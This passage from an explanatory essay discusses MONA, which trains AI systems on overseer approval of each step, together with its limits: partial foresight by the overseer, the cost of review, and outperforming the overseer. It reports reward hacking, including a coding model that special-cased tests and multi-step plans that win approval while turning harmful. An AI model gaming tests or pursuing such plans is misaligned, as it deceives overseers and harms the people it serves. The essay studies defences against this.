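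That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The program's average true score was −0.363, not far above the −0.50 it would get by wandering for 50 moves without scoring. It had barely learned the task, so the absence of interference is only weak evidence of safety, as Heath acknowledges. He did not test approval based on simulated outcomes, so the loan task remains the main evidence that such approval brings the undesired behaviour back.

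### What an overseer can foresee

Filan raised an objection from a 2020 essay by Richard Ngo. Suppose an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer correctly expects the book to sell well but doesn't realize that it will turn into propaganda. She approves the paragraph, and MONA reinforces the first step of a harmful plan. Lindner agreed that such a plan could earn high approval, but he thought training was unlikely to find it, because no step gets credit for making a later reward possible.

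The risk is greatest when an overseer can foresee that a plan will appear to succeed but not that it will do so in a bad way. If she foresees neither, she has no reason to favour the plan, and if she foresees both, she will reject it. Lindner thinks a person is unlikely to have such partial foresight, though he agrees that it could happen with a prediction market. Medicine gives more reason for concern, because a careful overseer would have approved the heart-rhythm drugs that later proved deadly.

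Farquhar and colleagues point out that training doesn't have to happen in real time, so a developer could commission a research project before deciding whether to approve a type of step. This helps when experts could work out the step's consequences with enough effort, but not when the only way to learn them is to observe new outcomes.

### Doing better than the overseer

A system trained on approval can still surpass its overseer, because people can recognise good ideas that they would not have had. Lindner finds it much easier to judge research proposals than to write them. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a result about this. Suppose the approval equals the total reward that an expert would expect to earn if she took over after the proposed step. If $V_\pi(s)$ is the expert's expected total from situation $s$, then

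$$V_{\text{MONA}}(s) \ge V_\pi(s)$$

For example, a doctor would normally choose treatment A, after which 70% of her patients recover. The system proposes treatment B, which she hadn't considered, and she estimates that 80% would recover if she managed their care afterward. MONA teaches the system to recommend B. But the proof assumes that her estimates are correct. If only 60% would recover after B, the system will do worse than she would have done alone.

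Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA will earn less of the measured reward than ordinary training, almost by definition. They think it would have had great difficulty learning a famous move that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move baffled top players at first, but they later recognised it as brilliant. Filan is less sure, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggests training a Go program on the approval of a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would be a good test of how much capability MONA loses, because a Go game has a clear result.

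The 2025 MONA paper advised against using the method for the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking. But a developer whose outcomes take ten years can't wait for them, which gives her another reason to use approval.

Ought expects strong pressure to reward results instead. Training a whole system on one overall measure almost always improves that measure, and systems trained this way have replaced more structured ones in image recognition and language processing. AI advisers face the same pressure even when real outcomes are years away, because user ratings are available immediately.

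### The cost of review

Lindner told Filan that collecting approval is expensive and probably costs more than MONA saves in computation. With five steps per answer, the 320,000 ratings per pass in the rubric example would become 1.6 million, which would take about 53,000 hours at two minutes each. Developers would therefore have to train a model to imitate the overseers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* warns that systems can game models trained to judge steps, much as they game the judges that score whole answers against rubrics.

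Longer steps need fewer judgements but are harder to evaluate. Lindner recommends the longest step in which the system could not cause catastrophic harm or start a plan that people could not undo. For example, an overseer might review an agent's approach after an hour of work instead of its final result after a day. Approval can also save some training. In some of the team's experiments, MONA found good first steps more easily and then explored from there.

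### Sound steps and bad advice

Small error rates add up over many steps. If an adviser gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the conclusion, only about 60% of its conclusions will be sound. A reviewer may also miss an error because the record looks tidy, as in Kano. And the process itself can be flawed even if the adviser follows every step correctly. A review of iron supplements that accepts only randomized trials, for instance, could miss a rare side effect that appears only in the records of millions of patients.

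The system also has an incentive to make each step look better than it is. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah acknowledge in *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, that their method does not address reward hacking within a single step. In the coding task, the model sometimes wrote programs that handled each test as a special case, and the team discouraged this by penalizing long programs. They argue that hacking within one step is easier to detect and less dangerous, because a single step gives the system fewer options and less influence. This argument is reasonable for an agent that acts for days but weaker for a medical adviser, since a single recommendation to stop taking a drug can kill a patient.

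The authors also don't guarantee that a series of steps will end well just because each one seemed best to the overseer. Late outcomes can help find such failures even if they are never used as rewards. As with rubric scores, a randomized trial could check whether patients do better with the version of an adviser whose steps earn more approval. If they did worse, the overseers would need to find out why before approving more steps of the same kind.
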